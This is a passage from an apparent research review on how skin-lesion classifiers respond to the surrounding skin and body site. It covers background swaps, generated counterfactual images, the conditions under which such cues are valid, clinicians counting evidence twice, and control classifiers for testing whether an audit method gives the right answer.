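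The variation of 0.25 is more informative than the 19.8% flip rate because it compares synthetic backgrounds with each other. If the team counted flips relative to the original picture, the flip rate would also include the effect of removing real skin texture, hair and rulers. In a larger test, with one swap for each of 342 pictures, the same kind of network's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

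However, the swaps may not have left the lesion fully intact. Attia and Mukherjee outlined each lesion using the network's own attribution maps, and these outlines matched experts' outlines poorly, sharing on average only 42% of their combined area. Some swaps must have painted over part of the lesion or left much of the original skin. A network retrained on pictures with swapped backgrounds changed its prediction in only 5.4% of cases, so damage to the lesion didn't make the other flips inevitable. But this network had trained on pictures made with the same kind of outline and could have learned to classify lesions despite the damage.

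The study is good evidence that changing the surrounding skin can change a diagnosis. It provides little evidence about body site, because the synthetic skin had no site-specific hair, pores or creases. A darker background also changes the contrast between lesion and skin, and that contrast may be useful for diagnosis.

The supplement to *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) describes a much smaller test on 16 pictures with a uniform white background, all from one Sydney hospital. The team made the background black, and the average uncertainty about whether the lesion was benign or malignant fell for all five methods they tested. Because there were so few pictures, they call the result only suggestive and don't report changes in accuracy. They also note that the edit changed the lighting and contrast around the lesion, so the test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect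 of the background.

The same study also examined body site, though without any swaps. After adjusting for diagnosis, hospital, age and other recorded facts, site explained at most about 1.5% of the variation in uncertainty across 3,617 pictures. That share is small, but uncertainty is a poor guide to bias. A classifier that confidently calls every scalp lesion benign would have low uncertainty on scalp pictures, and a rare site contributes little to an average over all pictures.

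The images needed for a proper body-site experiment may already exist. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, used an image generator to erase the lesions from DDI photographs, leaving 309 pictures of apparently healthy skin. They pasted 334 real lesions onto these backgrounds and discarded the 22% of combinations that put a lesion too close to the edge of the skin or in some other unsuitable place. They released the remaining 80,427 pictures, which show each lesion on about 240 backgrounds on average.

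They used the pictures to train classifiers and didn't measure how a classifier's output for one lesion changed with the background. An auditor could measure this for any classifier not trained on DDI, if each of the 309 backgrounds had a body-site label. The photographs all come from Stanford, which reduces the differences between clinics. The healthy versions could be used for the test without a lesion. But the composites reuse the same backgrounds, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If 20 of the backgrounds are faces, thousands of composites still show only those 20 faces.

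An earlier paper, *Skin Cancer Detection and Tracking using Data Synthesis and Deep Learning* (2016), blended pictures from a set of 1,300 lesions into 400 photographs of backs, legs and chests to train networks to find lesions and track them over time. It used Poisson editing, which hides the seam by shifting the colours of the pasted region to match its surroundings. This would be a drawback in an audit, because the lesion's colours would change along with the site. Copying the pixels exactly keeps the lesion the same but leaves a visible mismatch at the edge, so it would help to try both methods.

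Simulated images avoid the seam between the lesion and the surrounding skin. *S-SYNTH* (2024) renders images from three-dimensional models of skin that include tissue layers, blood vessels, hair and a lesion. A researcher could keep the lesion and lighting fixed and add only hair, to test whether a classifier responds to hair cover or to something else about a scalp. Any effect would then need checking on photographs of real lesions.

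No published study seems to have placed the same real lesion on several body sites and measured how a diagnostic classifier's prediction changes. The preprint *Sun-Exposure and Lesion Location Bias in Deep Learning Models* describes the influence of body site and sun exposure on the performance of dermoscopic image classifiers as understudied.

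## What do generated counterfactual images reveal about background skin?

Swapping the background tests a change the researcher chose in advance, such as a scalp in place of plain skin, so it can miss a cue that nobody suspected. To make counterfactual images, the researcher instead chooses the answer the classifier should give, and a generative model (a network that produces images) learns to alter a picture until the classifier gives that answer. The doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) defines counterfactuals as images that show which realistic alterations change the classifier's prediction.

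Most of what generated counterfactual images have revealed about background skin comes from one study by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. They posted it in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

### Training a generator to change the answer

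The generator receives a picture x and a target c for the classifier's output, and returns an altered picture G(x, c). There are ten possible targets: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The classifier's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the generator to lower the sum of three losses:

L = L_real + 3 L_rec + L_f

The first loss, L_real, encourages the generator to produce realistic images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies generated images as real.

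The last, L_f, compares the classifier's output p for the altered picture with the target t:

L_f = t ln(t / p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) / (1 − p))

With a target of 0.95, an output of 0.1 costs 1.99 and an output of 0.9 costs only 0.02.

The middle loss, L_rec, keeps the picture recognisable. If c₀ is the target nearest to the original picture's score, then

L_rec = ‖x − G(x, c₀)‖ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), c₀)‖

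where the bars stand for the total difference between two pictures, pixel by pixel. The generator has to return the picture unchanged when the target matches its current score. It also has to be able to undo its own alterations. The weight of 3 was a judgement by eye. An earlier version of the method used 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until they could see the changes, so "just enough to change the answer" partly reflects what a person can notice.

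For each original, the team generated a "benign" version with a low score and a "malignant" version with a high one. In one example, Scanoma, a phone app, scored the original at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94. Comparing the two versions is safer than comparing either with the original, because a generator may leave traces, such as a slight blur, on everything it produces, and those traces largely cancel out if both versions have them.

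The generator might also change a feature that merely accompanies malignancy. In the earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared each generated picture with real pictures that had received a similar score. If high-scoring pictures often contained rulers, training would reward the generator for adding rulers even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave's team fixed this by having the discriminator compare generated pictures with real pictures of any score.

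They tested the change with a classifier trained on pictures without red dots and generators trained on pictures with a red dot in the corner of every melanoma picture. The earlier method altered the dot, wrongly suggesting that the classifier used it, and the new one left it alone. This is good evidence that the new method avoids one kind of false finding. But a dot in a corner has no physical link to the lesion, and redness or skin colour may be harder to separate from what the classifier uses.

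### Five classifiers and two blinded dermatologists

The study covered research networks and consumer products:

- DeepDerm is a reconstruction of a well-known research network from 2017, trained on dermoscopic and clinical images.
- ModelDerm 2018 is a research network trained only on clinical images. A later version has European approval as a medical device.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps whose makers have not published their training methods.
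- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller rebuild of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, trained only on dermoscopic images of light skin.

The team used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k, all showing melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble them. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image collection. Training each generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics card.

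They then discarded images with visible flaws and pairs whose scores did not fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. To keep the comparison fair, they kept an original only if it passed for every classifier. That left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

Two dermatologists, both members of the research team, judged the pairs independently. They didn't know which version was the "malignant" one, and they saw the pairs from different classifiers in shuffled order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned those descriptions into a list of options for the rest, with free text still allowed. At about half an hour per 20 pairs, judging all the pairs would take each dermatologist around 24 hours.

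For every classifier and both kinds of image, the dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference, and in most pairs. Darker lesions generally went with higher scores, as they would for a dermatologist, except when ModelDerm scored dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. More colours in a lesion also tended to go with malignancy, as did an irregular pigment network for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD. Doctors use that sign too. The classifiers had therefore learned some of the signs that dermatologists use, though none of them performed satisfactorily on DDI.

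### What changed in the surrounding skin

Background differences were common too. This table lists those among each classifier's ten most frequent differences, starting with the most frequent.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Pink tint, widened vessels, brown spots, redness | Darker skin, hair, brown spots, redness |
| ModelDerm | Skin grooves, hair, pink tint | Redness, pink or red tint, darker skin |
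| Scanoma | Skin grooves, pink tint, net-like pattern, widened vessels, brown spots | Redness, brown spots, darker skin, widened vessels |
| SSCD | Pink tint, brown spots | Darker skin, redness, brown spots, hair, pink or red tint |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pink tint, redness, hair, darker skin | Darker skin, redness, widened vessels |

Darker skin was the only background change with a consistent direction. In clinical images, it appeared in the malignant versions for all five classifiers, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC. Sometimes the darkening formed a rim that made the lesion look larger, sometimes it deepened a shadow, and sometimes it covered the skin fairly evenly. Even darkening could represent a darker skin tone or just a darker photograph, and the generator doesn't separate the two. Either would be a concern, because many cameras are set up to render light skin well and may not render dark skin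 as well.

Hair was usually associated with the generated benign versions of dermoscopic images, but could be associated with the malignant versions of clinical images. ModelDerm had missed a melanoma in one dermoscopic image. The generated version it called malignant had less hair on the surrounding skin, more redness, and a paler lesion.

Prominent skin grooves were associated with the benign versions of images for Scanoma and ModelDerm, but rarely came up for the other three classifiers. Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as malignant, apparently in part because the surrounding skin had few visible grooves.

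Pinker images received benign predictions from DeepDerm and malignant predictions from Scanoma. Brown spots also shifted predictions toward benign for some classifiers and toward malignant for others. In the Scanoma example above, the benign version had fewer brown spots. The effects of redness and widened vessels varied between classifiers, and could differ between dermoscopic and clinical images for the same classifier. An audit of one skin classifier is therefore a poor guide to how background skin will affect another's predictions.

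The team also made three kinds of attribution map for SIIM-ISIC, including Grad-CAM, but could conclude from them only that the classifier may focus on the lesion. The counterfactuals for the same pictures showed redness, a blue-white veil and extra colours. This fits the argument that attribution maps locate influential pixels without identifying which feature in them matters, although the comparison used only a few pictures.

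### Hair and grooves as clues to body site

DeGrave and colleagues point out that hair may suggest where on the body a lesion sits. Skin grooves may do the same, for example on palms and soles, but they can also reflect age or sun exposure. The study had no labels for body site, so this is an interpretation of the results that the team did not test.

Hair can reasonably be interpreted as a cue for body site. Its link to benign predictions in dermoscopic images matches the direction of the lower scores that Janizek and colleagues found for scalp backgrounds in a different model. But hair also grows on forearms and chests, and a classifier could respond to hair itself without encoding "scalp". The case for grooves is weaker because a sharper photograph also shows more of them. Blurriness was among SSCD's ten most frequent differences, so sharpness can affect a classifier's predictions.

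Some lesion features may also be clues to body site. SSCD's counterfactuals varied the follicles or pores inside the lesion, which are typical of facial lesions. ModelDerm's varied a red "strawberry pattern" that dermatologists associate with facial actinic keratoses, which are precancerous growths.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

DeGrave and colleagues also checked the counterfactuals by changing only colour, the one feature they could reliably change on its own. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that separates lightness from tint, shifted the tint by a fixed amount they judged visible but plausible, and ran the classifiers again. They repeated this for tints all around the colour circle.

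DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the counterfactuals had implied. The largest average change across all classifiers and tints was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. At a threshold of 0.5, that would change the prediction for a lesion scored at 0.6 from malignant to benign. Digital cameras make similar adjustments when they correct for the colour of the light, so the same lesion could get a different prediction under different lighting.

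This is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on a generator or on human visual judgement. However, the shift recoloured the lesion along with the skin, so it shows that the classifiers respond to the overall tint of a picture but can't isolate the effect of the colour of the skin around the lesion. The team also came to interpret "pinker background skin" as a change in overall tint. The study had no equivalent check for hair, grooves or brown spots.

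### How often a feature changes is not how much it matters

How often dermatologists note a difference may not match how much it changes the classifier's output. If a generator darkens the lesion and removes some hair in every picture, the dermatologists will record both differences equally often, even if darkening adds 2 to the logit and removing hair adds 0.1. The colour experiment suggests that this mismatch also occurs in real classifiers. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most when the colours shifted.

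How often a change appears also depends on the generator. If recolouring skin is easier for a generator than drawing hairs, it will recolour skin more often, even if the classifier responds equally to both. The pictures matter too, since a generator can't remove hair from skin that has none. The study would have missed coloured patches because they were rare in the pictures examined, although Nauta and colleagues showed how much they can matter. The dermatologists could also record only what they could see and name. Retraining a generator for Scanoma produced the same main changes in the examples shown, and the two readers' results seldom conflicted, so chance is probably a smaller problem than these biases.

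Several features usually change together, and the realism loss may be partly responsible. If a redder lesion looks more natural on redder skin, this loss can push the generator to redden both, even for a classifier that responds only to the lesion. The red-dot test doesn't rule this out. Newer generators still have this problem. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, the setting meant to change pigmentation changed the blue-white veil more than it changed pigmentation.

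The preprint describes the classifiers as relying on the features that differed. In the thesis, DeGrave more often describes what the counterfactuals "display" or "suggest". The thesis's softer wording fits the evidence for hair, grooves and brown spots, but the evidence for overall tint supports the preprint's stronger claim.

This kind of generator has difficulty changing the body site. To turn a back into a scalp, it would have to replace nearly all the visible skin and still be able to restore the original. Once the pores and creases of the back are gone, the generator has little to restore them from, so L_rec discourages the change. Adding a few hairs or darkening the skin is much easier to undo. None of the ten lists of frequent differences includes a change of body part, but because of how the generators were trained, this is not evidence that the classifiers ignore body site.

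### Diffusion models and more selective edits

Newer studies mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell diffusion counterfactuals of the retina from real images.

A realistic counterfactual isn't necessarily faithful to the classifier, though. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision rule, the generator's learned model of a normal image, or an artefact of the optimisation, and that these are hard to tell apart. Its method therefore uses no generator and builds the altered image from the classifier's own explanations. On this view, the most informative image for an audit is one that is close to the original but classified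 as the other class, whether or not it looks real. This avoids bias from a generator, but dermatologists may find it harder to describe an unrealistic change in medical terms.

Another response is to change one named feature at a time, though this makes the search less open-ended. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used a diffusion model to insert single artefacts into pictures from ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), so that each picture had a matched version without the artefact. The classifiers were most sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches. All three are localised, so the ranking doesn't show how much a diffuse cue such as skin texture matters.

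Two of their other findings are more relevant to the background. As in the masking study by Bissoto and colleagues, classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion alone or the background alone. The broad areas of colour and shade that a low-pass filter keeps were also essential for predicting melanoma. Such a filter keeps both a skin tint and a dark lesion on pale skin, so the classifiers could be relying on either.

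Gradual edits can measure how strong an effect is, which the frequency counts of DeGrave and colleagues could not. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) changes a property in small steps and records how steeply the output responds. It tested coloured patches in four network designs. Networks trained on data in which half the naevi had patches responded most strongly, and those trained on skin images without patches responded little. Networks trained only on everyday photographs fell in between, so a network can be somewhat sensitive to patches before it is trained on any skin images. The same measurement would work for hair if a tool could add it gradually. *OASIS* (2026), a simulator that adds hair, vessels and rulers to skin images, could supply such edits.

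A body-site audit needs an editor that changes everything except the lesion. In *Context-Preserving Dermoscopic Editing*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues point out that general-purpose editors often alter the entire picture or fail to preserve the tissue around the edit. Their method uses a mask to confine changes to the lesion, which is the reverse of what the audit needs. In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) already use a diffusion model to repaint the area outside the key region, although they aimed to reduce shortcuts rather than measure them.

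A diffusion model that has learned which lesions occur on which skin might generate a background that fits the lesion instead of the requested body site, even if the lesion is kept unchanged. Dermatologists could check for this by identifying the body site in each edited image without knowing which site the auditor requested.

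## When is the surrounding skin valid evidence?

A classifier that responds to the surrounding skin may be using valid evidence. Dermatologists also consider where a lesion sits, for medical reasons.

### Why dermatologists ask about body site

The main types of melanoma tend to appear on different parts of the body. Superficial spreading melanoma accounts for 70–80% of cases and is most frequent on the trunk in men and on the legs in women, according to *Melanoma Management*, a 2022 review. *A Narrative Review of Current Knowledge on Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that it can arise almost anywhere except the palms and soles. *Recent Successes and Future Directions in Immunotherapy of Cutaneous Melanoma* describes two rarer types. Lentigo maligna melanoma appears almost exclusively on the sun-exposed skin of the head, neck and arms, mostly in very old people. Acral lentiginous melanoma appears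 on the palms and soles and under the nails.

Body site also affects how a lesion should look. Tschandl and colleagues note in their HAM10000 paper that seborrhoeic keratoses, for example, look different at different sites. Follicle openings normally leave gaps in the pigment of a facial lesion, but a similar pattern on the back would need another explanation.

The body sites with the most melanomas are not necessarily those where a lesion is most likely to be melanoma. In the HAM10000 counts by Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues, most melanomas came from the trunk, arms and legs, but a lesion on the face or head was more likely to be melanoma.

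Where melanomas occur also varies between populations. In *Cutaneous and mucosal melanoma among the Palestinian population*, 15 of 47 skin melanomas were on the soles or under the nails and only five were on the trunk. *Skin cancer risk factors among Black South Africans* found that 36 of 61 melanomas in women and 27 of 40 in men were on the lower limbs. These series are small and don't report what share of lesions at each site are malignant. Still, they are a reason not to use a classifier in other populations if it has learned from mostly European patients that lesions on the soles are low-risk.

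### Sun damage around actinic keratoses

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) made the best-known argument that a network's use of the background can be medically sound, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They trained a network on HAM10000 to sort lesions into seven diagnostic groups. One group combined pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous, with Bowen's disease, a very early skin cancer.

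The team made a Grad-CAM attribution map for every picture in the collection. Using hand-drawn outlines of the lesions, they divided the average heat per background pixel by the average heat per lesion pixel. The ratio averaged 0.48 when the network predicted the actinic keratosis group and 0.32 when it predicted anything else (P = 4.6 × 10⁻¹²). Even when the network predicted actinic keratosis, the average lesion pixel had about twice the heat of the average background pixel. But if a lesion fills a quarter of the picture, 59% of the total heat is on the background at a ratio of 0.48, and 49% at a ratio of 0.32.

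The maps showed only where the network's evidence seemed to lie. Because ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses, the researchers interpreted the extra heat on the maps as a response to sun-damaged skin. They also suggested that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue, which could explain why networks had done better than experts at recognising the condition.

To test whether the clue helps people, the team gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute lecture on dermoscopy and asked them to diagnose 25 pictures. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around actinic keratoses, and the students repeated the test. Among the 189 students analyzed, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

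In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a short article about the study, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that the teaching improved accuracy for pigmented lesions in general, not only for actinic keratoses. But nearly all of the improvement appears to come from the actinic keratosis group. Six of the 25 pictures belonged to that group, so a gain of 14.8 points on those six would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points.

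The experiment also had no control group that repeated the test without the clue, so some of the gain could come from seeing the pictures a second time or from choosing the diagnosis the lecturer had just mentioned, actinic keratosis. That diagnosis was correct for 24% of the test pictures, but its category makes up only 3% of HAM10000, so choosing it more often would help much less on a typical mix of lesions. The students did no worse overall on the other diagnoses, which suggests that they did more than guess "actinic keratosis" everywhere.

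HAM10000 is a poor dataset for testing whether the network used sun damage. Of the 327 pictures in the actinic keratosis group, 295 came from the Queensland practice. The group made up 13% of the Queensland pictures and 0.4% of the Vienna ones, so a network could have learned a great deal about this diagnosis just by recognising the practice. The extra heat on the background could reflect sun damage or some other difference between the two clinics, and the students' improvement can't show which the network used.

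### Models that receive the body site on purpose

Some developers deliberately supply the body site as an input. In *Beyond Visual Image*, Esgario and Krohling (2022) describe a 2009 system that performed better when it combined an image classifier's result with the patient's skin type, age, sex and affected body part.

Liao and Luo (2017), in *A Deep Multi-task Learning Approach to Skin Lesion Classification*, used body site only as a training signal. They trained one network on 21,657 photographs from an online atlas to predict both lesion type (25 classes) and body site (23 classes). The training loss summed the losses for the two tasks, which encouraged the shared layers to learn features useful for both. For lesion type, mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks the correct answers (1 is perfect), rose from 0.726 to 0.757.

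Several lesion types strongly associated with particular body sites gained at least 0.04, but alopecia (hair loss) went from 0.845 to 0.843 despite its very strong association with the scalp. In an example picture, the network's attribution maps for "alopecia" and "scalp" looked nearly the same, and Liao and Luo concluded that the network almost always predicted alopecia when a picture showed a scalp. One example is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a network can rely too heavily on a valid association.

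*Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* (R J, Kaushik and Sivaswamy, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much body site adds to melanoma diagnosis. The paper was posted in September 2026, but its project page dates the work to a 2023 workshop. The model compares all of a patient's photographed lesions, because a mole unlike its neighbours (an "ugly duckling") is suspicious. The researchers tested it on 33,126 dermoscopic images from 2,056 patients, with 584 melanomas.

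| Information the model receives | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lesion | 0.837 | 88.7% | 64.3% |
| All the patient's lesions | 0.856 | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| All lesions and their body sites | 0.861 | 82.7% | 75.3% |
| All lesions, age and sex | 0.854 | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| All of the above | 0.850 | 87.6% | 68.3% |

Adding body site to the comparison between lesions raised the AUC by only 0.005, and the paper gives no margin of error. The 17.15% improvement in specificity reported in the abstract is relative to the model that was given one lesion at a time, so it includes the benefit of comparing lesions.

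The larger change was in the balance of errors. Across the whole collection, the model with body site would miss about 24 more melanomas and raise about 1,700 fewer false alarms than the model without it. The team chose a new threshold for each version of the model, so some of this shift may come from the threshold rather than body site.

*GAMF-Net* (Zhuo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger gain from a wider set of facts. The study used 2,298 smartphone photographs of six skin conditions and added ten facts about the patient and lesion, including age, cancer history, body region, itching and bleeding. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the six conditions, rose from 61.5% to 70.1%. Simply joining the facts to the image features gave 61.7%, so the method of combining them mattered.

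Their model first computes a logit for each condition from the image. It sorts the ten facts into three groups, and each available group g contributes a correction:

final logits = image logits + average over g of correction_g

Balanced accuracy fell to 66.6% without the group that contains body region. But that group also contains itching, growth, pain, change, bleeding and elevation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of body region.

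### Four conditions for a valid cue

These results give only modest support for body site as an input, and even a medically sound cue can do harm inside a classifier. It may stand for the clinic as well as the disease, or lower the scores of the few cancers that appear in unusual places. A background cue is acceptable if it meets four conditions:

- Its link to the disease has a medical cause.
- The link holds at the clinic that uses the classifier.
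- The cue adds to the evidence from the lesion without overriding it.
- The clinician can see that the classifier has used it.

Knowing the medical cause of a link between surrounding skin and a diagnosis helps predict when the link will fail. Sunlight will still cause actinic keratoses after a clinic buys a new camera, but a link that depends on the old camera's colours may disappear. A medical cause is not enough to make the skin useful evidence, because the strength of the link can still vary. In a practice where nearly every patient has severe sun damage, the damage does little to distinguish one lesion from another.

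The surrounding skin can add evidence without overriding the evidence from the lesion. If a facial background lowers the logit by a fixed 1.6, as in the earlier example, a lesion that looks suspicious enough can still cross the threshold. A network that classifies every scalp lesion as benign would give the same result whatever the lesion looked like. The corrections in Zhuo and colleagues' model are easy to inspect, but their size has no limit, so this design alone doesn't prevent them from overriding the lesion evidence.

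### Counting body site twice

The classifier's use of body site should be visible to the doctor, who usually knows where the lesion is and may already have allowed for it. In the earlier example, melanoma rates were 5% on the face and 20% on the trunk. If those rates hold at the clinic, 17% is the correct probability for the suspicious facial lesion. But suppose the doctor assumes the 17% reflects only the lesion's appearance and lowers it again because melanoma is rarer on the face. The odds fall from 4 to 19 to about 1 to 23, a probability of 4%. A doctor who biopsies at 10% would then not biopsy the lesion.

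Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. When the overlap is small, the advice still helps. When it is moderate, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable system makes up for counting the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is large, either the person or the system alone does better than the person with advice.

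Radiologists seem to count the same evidence twice when they use AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information, though they also gave the predictions too little weight. None of this work measured whether dermatologists count body site twice. Double counting need not cancel the benefit of AI advice. In the 2020 study by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, seeing the network's probabilities for all seven diagnostic groups raised 302 readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

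Showing the image score separately from the correction for body site would help the doctor avoid counting the site twice. Some double counting could remain, because the image score may already reflect the site through the surrounding skin.

### Sun damage, scalp hair and pink tint

The four conditions give different answers for three cues that researchers have linked to skin classifiers.

| Cue | Medical cause | Holds at the clinic | Adds without overriding | Visible to the clinician |
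|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun damage | Yes, for several diseases | Needs a local check | Uncertain | Only if the system reports it |
| Scalp hair | Indirect at best | Doubtful | Uncertain | Usually not |
| Pink tint | None if it comes from the camera or lighting | Unlikely | Can change a borderline result | Usually not |

Sun damage is the most defensible evidence from surrounding skin, but its value depends on which diagnoses are being compared. It helps separate an actinic keratosis from a lesion unrelated to sunlight. It is much less useful for separating an actinic keratosis from lentigo maligna melanoma, which also arises on badly sun-damaged skin. A network that treats sun damage as strong evidence for actinic keratosis could miss the melanoma. It could also miss virus-caused cases of Bowen's disease, which may have no sun damage around them.

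Hair is a weak substitute for body site, because it also grows elsewhere on the body and many scalps are bald. The HAM10000 counts can't show whether lower scores for scalps are justified, because they group the face with the rest of the head. A developer who wants the model to use body site would do better to give it "scalp" as a recorded input, which the clinician can see and correct.

Pink tint is the clearest example of invalid evidence. It can come from lighting or colour balance, as DeGrave explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), and its opposite effects on DeepDerm and Scanoma are hard to reconcile with a shared medical meaning. Real redness around a lesion could be valid evidence, since inflamed skin may carry information about the disease, but a classifier would need to distinguish it from a tint caused by warm lighting.

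### What remains in dispute

Specialists disagree about how suspicious to be of background cues. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues argue that attention to the background can reflect a valid medical concept. The Allen School article says dermatologists would typically not consider hair or pink surrounding skin medically relevant, and Janizek and colleagues say the same of a face in the background. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of examples, because sun damage has a much better medical explanation than pinkness.

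It is harder to agree on whether the classifier or a doctor should take body site into account. A classifier that ignores the site might be acceptable when a dermatologist makes the final decision, and there is a good argument for having it assess only the lesion and leaving the site to the dermatologist. The same classifier might not be acceptable in a phone app, where no doctor adds that information and ignoring the site could make the advice worse.

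People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to weigh missed melanomas against needless biopsies. A classifier that uses body site may spare many patients a needless biopsy but miss a few more melanomas, as the results of R J and colleagues suggest. If those missed melanomas are mostly at rare sites, the patients who have them are harmed while the benefit goes mainly to others. Some doctors would accept that for a large enough drop in biopsies, but others would insist on a minimum sensitivity at every site.

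## How can one tell whether an audit gives the right answer?

An audit can identify a plausible feature that the classifier ignores, or miss one that it uses, and still look convincing. Rahman and colleagues tried two kinds of audit on the same six melanoma classifiers and got conflicting answers. When they fitted the classifiers' logits on real pictures to scores for seven lesion features, blood vessels had the largest effect in all six. When they altered one feature at a time in generated pictures, vessels raised the logit by an average of 0.29, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation. Dermatologists look for both features, so either answer would have seemed plausible on its own.

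Laboratories that test blood for a virus routinely deal with this problem by also testing one sample known to contain the virus and one known not to. If the test misses the virus in the first sample, it could also miss it in a patient's blood. If it detects the virus in the second, a positive result is little evidence that the patient has the virus.

Auditors can check an audit by running it on control classifiers. A positive control is trained to rely on a known feature. A negative control is trained on shuffled labels, so it could not learn what melanoma looks like. Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps with planted tags and blur, and Janizek and colleagues tested concept ranking with drawn shapes. Rahman's team used features that dermatologists look for in real lesions.

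### Editing one feature at a time

Rahman and colleagues' November 2026 study used the seven items of a checklist with which doctors score dermoscopic images: pigment network, blue-white veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded). All seven are features of the lesion, so the study doesn't test whether an audit can find a background cue. But its controls failed in ways that would also affect an audit for body site.

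The team trained a diffusion model on ISIC 2020 images, each with seven scores between 0 and 1 from a separate network trained on experts' labels. To audit a classifier, they raised one score from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how much the classifier's logit changed. They repeated this from four starting points, two based on real images and two more extreme.

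The generator needed correcting before use. At first, about 80% of its test pictures had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real pictures, because the average colour of the starting noise carried over into the finished picture. Adjusting the noise cut this to between 7% and 13%. Changing only the colour target moved the classifiers' logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, so an auditor who generates new backgrounds would also need to check their colours against those of real pictures.

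The edits also had side effects. Only four of the seven settings raised their own feature more than any other setting did. One of those four, the pigmentation setting, raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations (SD) but pigmentation by only 3.2. The vessel setting lowered the pigment network, which hid part of the classifiers' response to vessels and helps explain the conflict between the two audits. Similarly, a setting for "scalp" that also darkened the picture could hide or exaggerate the effect of the scalp. The pictures were only 128 pixels wide, probably too small to show pores or fine hair well.

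### A control that learned the wrong feature

Before running the audit, the team decided that a control would pass if editing its target feature raised the control's logit significantly, and by more than any other edit, from at least three of the four starting points. For the first positive controls, they trained one network to separate the quarter of pictures with the highest pigmentation scores from the quarter with the lowest, and another to do the same for veil scores. The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points, and the veil control failed from all four.

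The veil control failed because hardly any pictures show a veil. Only 41 of 33,126 had a veil score of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters therefore differed by just 0.33 SD in veil, but by 1.22 SD in blood vessels and 1.12 SD in pigment network. A network trained to tell them apart could do so mostly from the other features. Adding vessels raised its logit by 4.9 and adding a veil raised it by 1.2, so the audit may have described the network correctly. (The veil setting was also one of the three weak ones.)

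The team's version of concept activation vectors passed the same veil control. This method finds the direction in a network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from random ones. The team's version passed because the team had chosen its example pictures with the same scores that defined the control, which made the result circular. Passing or failing a badly made control therefore doesn't show whether a method is sound.

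One could test an audit on a network trained to separate scalp pictures from trunk pictures in HAM10000, but the network might rely on sun damage or traits of the Queensland camera instead of body site. If the audit then pointed to sun damage, the auditor couldn't tell whether the audit was wrong or the network had relied on sun damage.

### Matching the pictures

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls from matched pairs. For each picture with a high score for the target feature, they found one with a low score, the same melanoma label and similar scores for the other six features. The paired pictures differed by 2.14 to 4.17 SD in the target feature and by at most 0.158 SD in any other feature. The team trained four networks for each of the four features with usable settings, 16 in all.

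The team had used the same scores to train the generator and to define the controls, so an error in the scores could help a control pass. They therefore made a second set of controls with scores from another network.

| Audit method | Targets found, first set | Targets found, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Editing generated pictures | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Concept activation vectors, team's version | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
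| Concept activation vectors, standard software | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Fitting logits to feature scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

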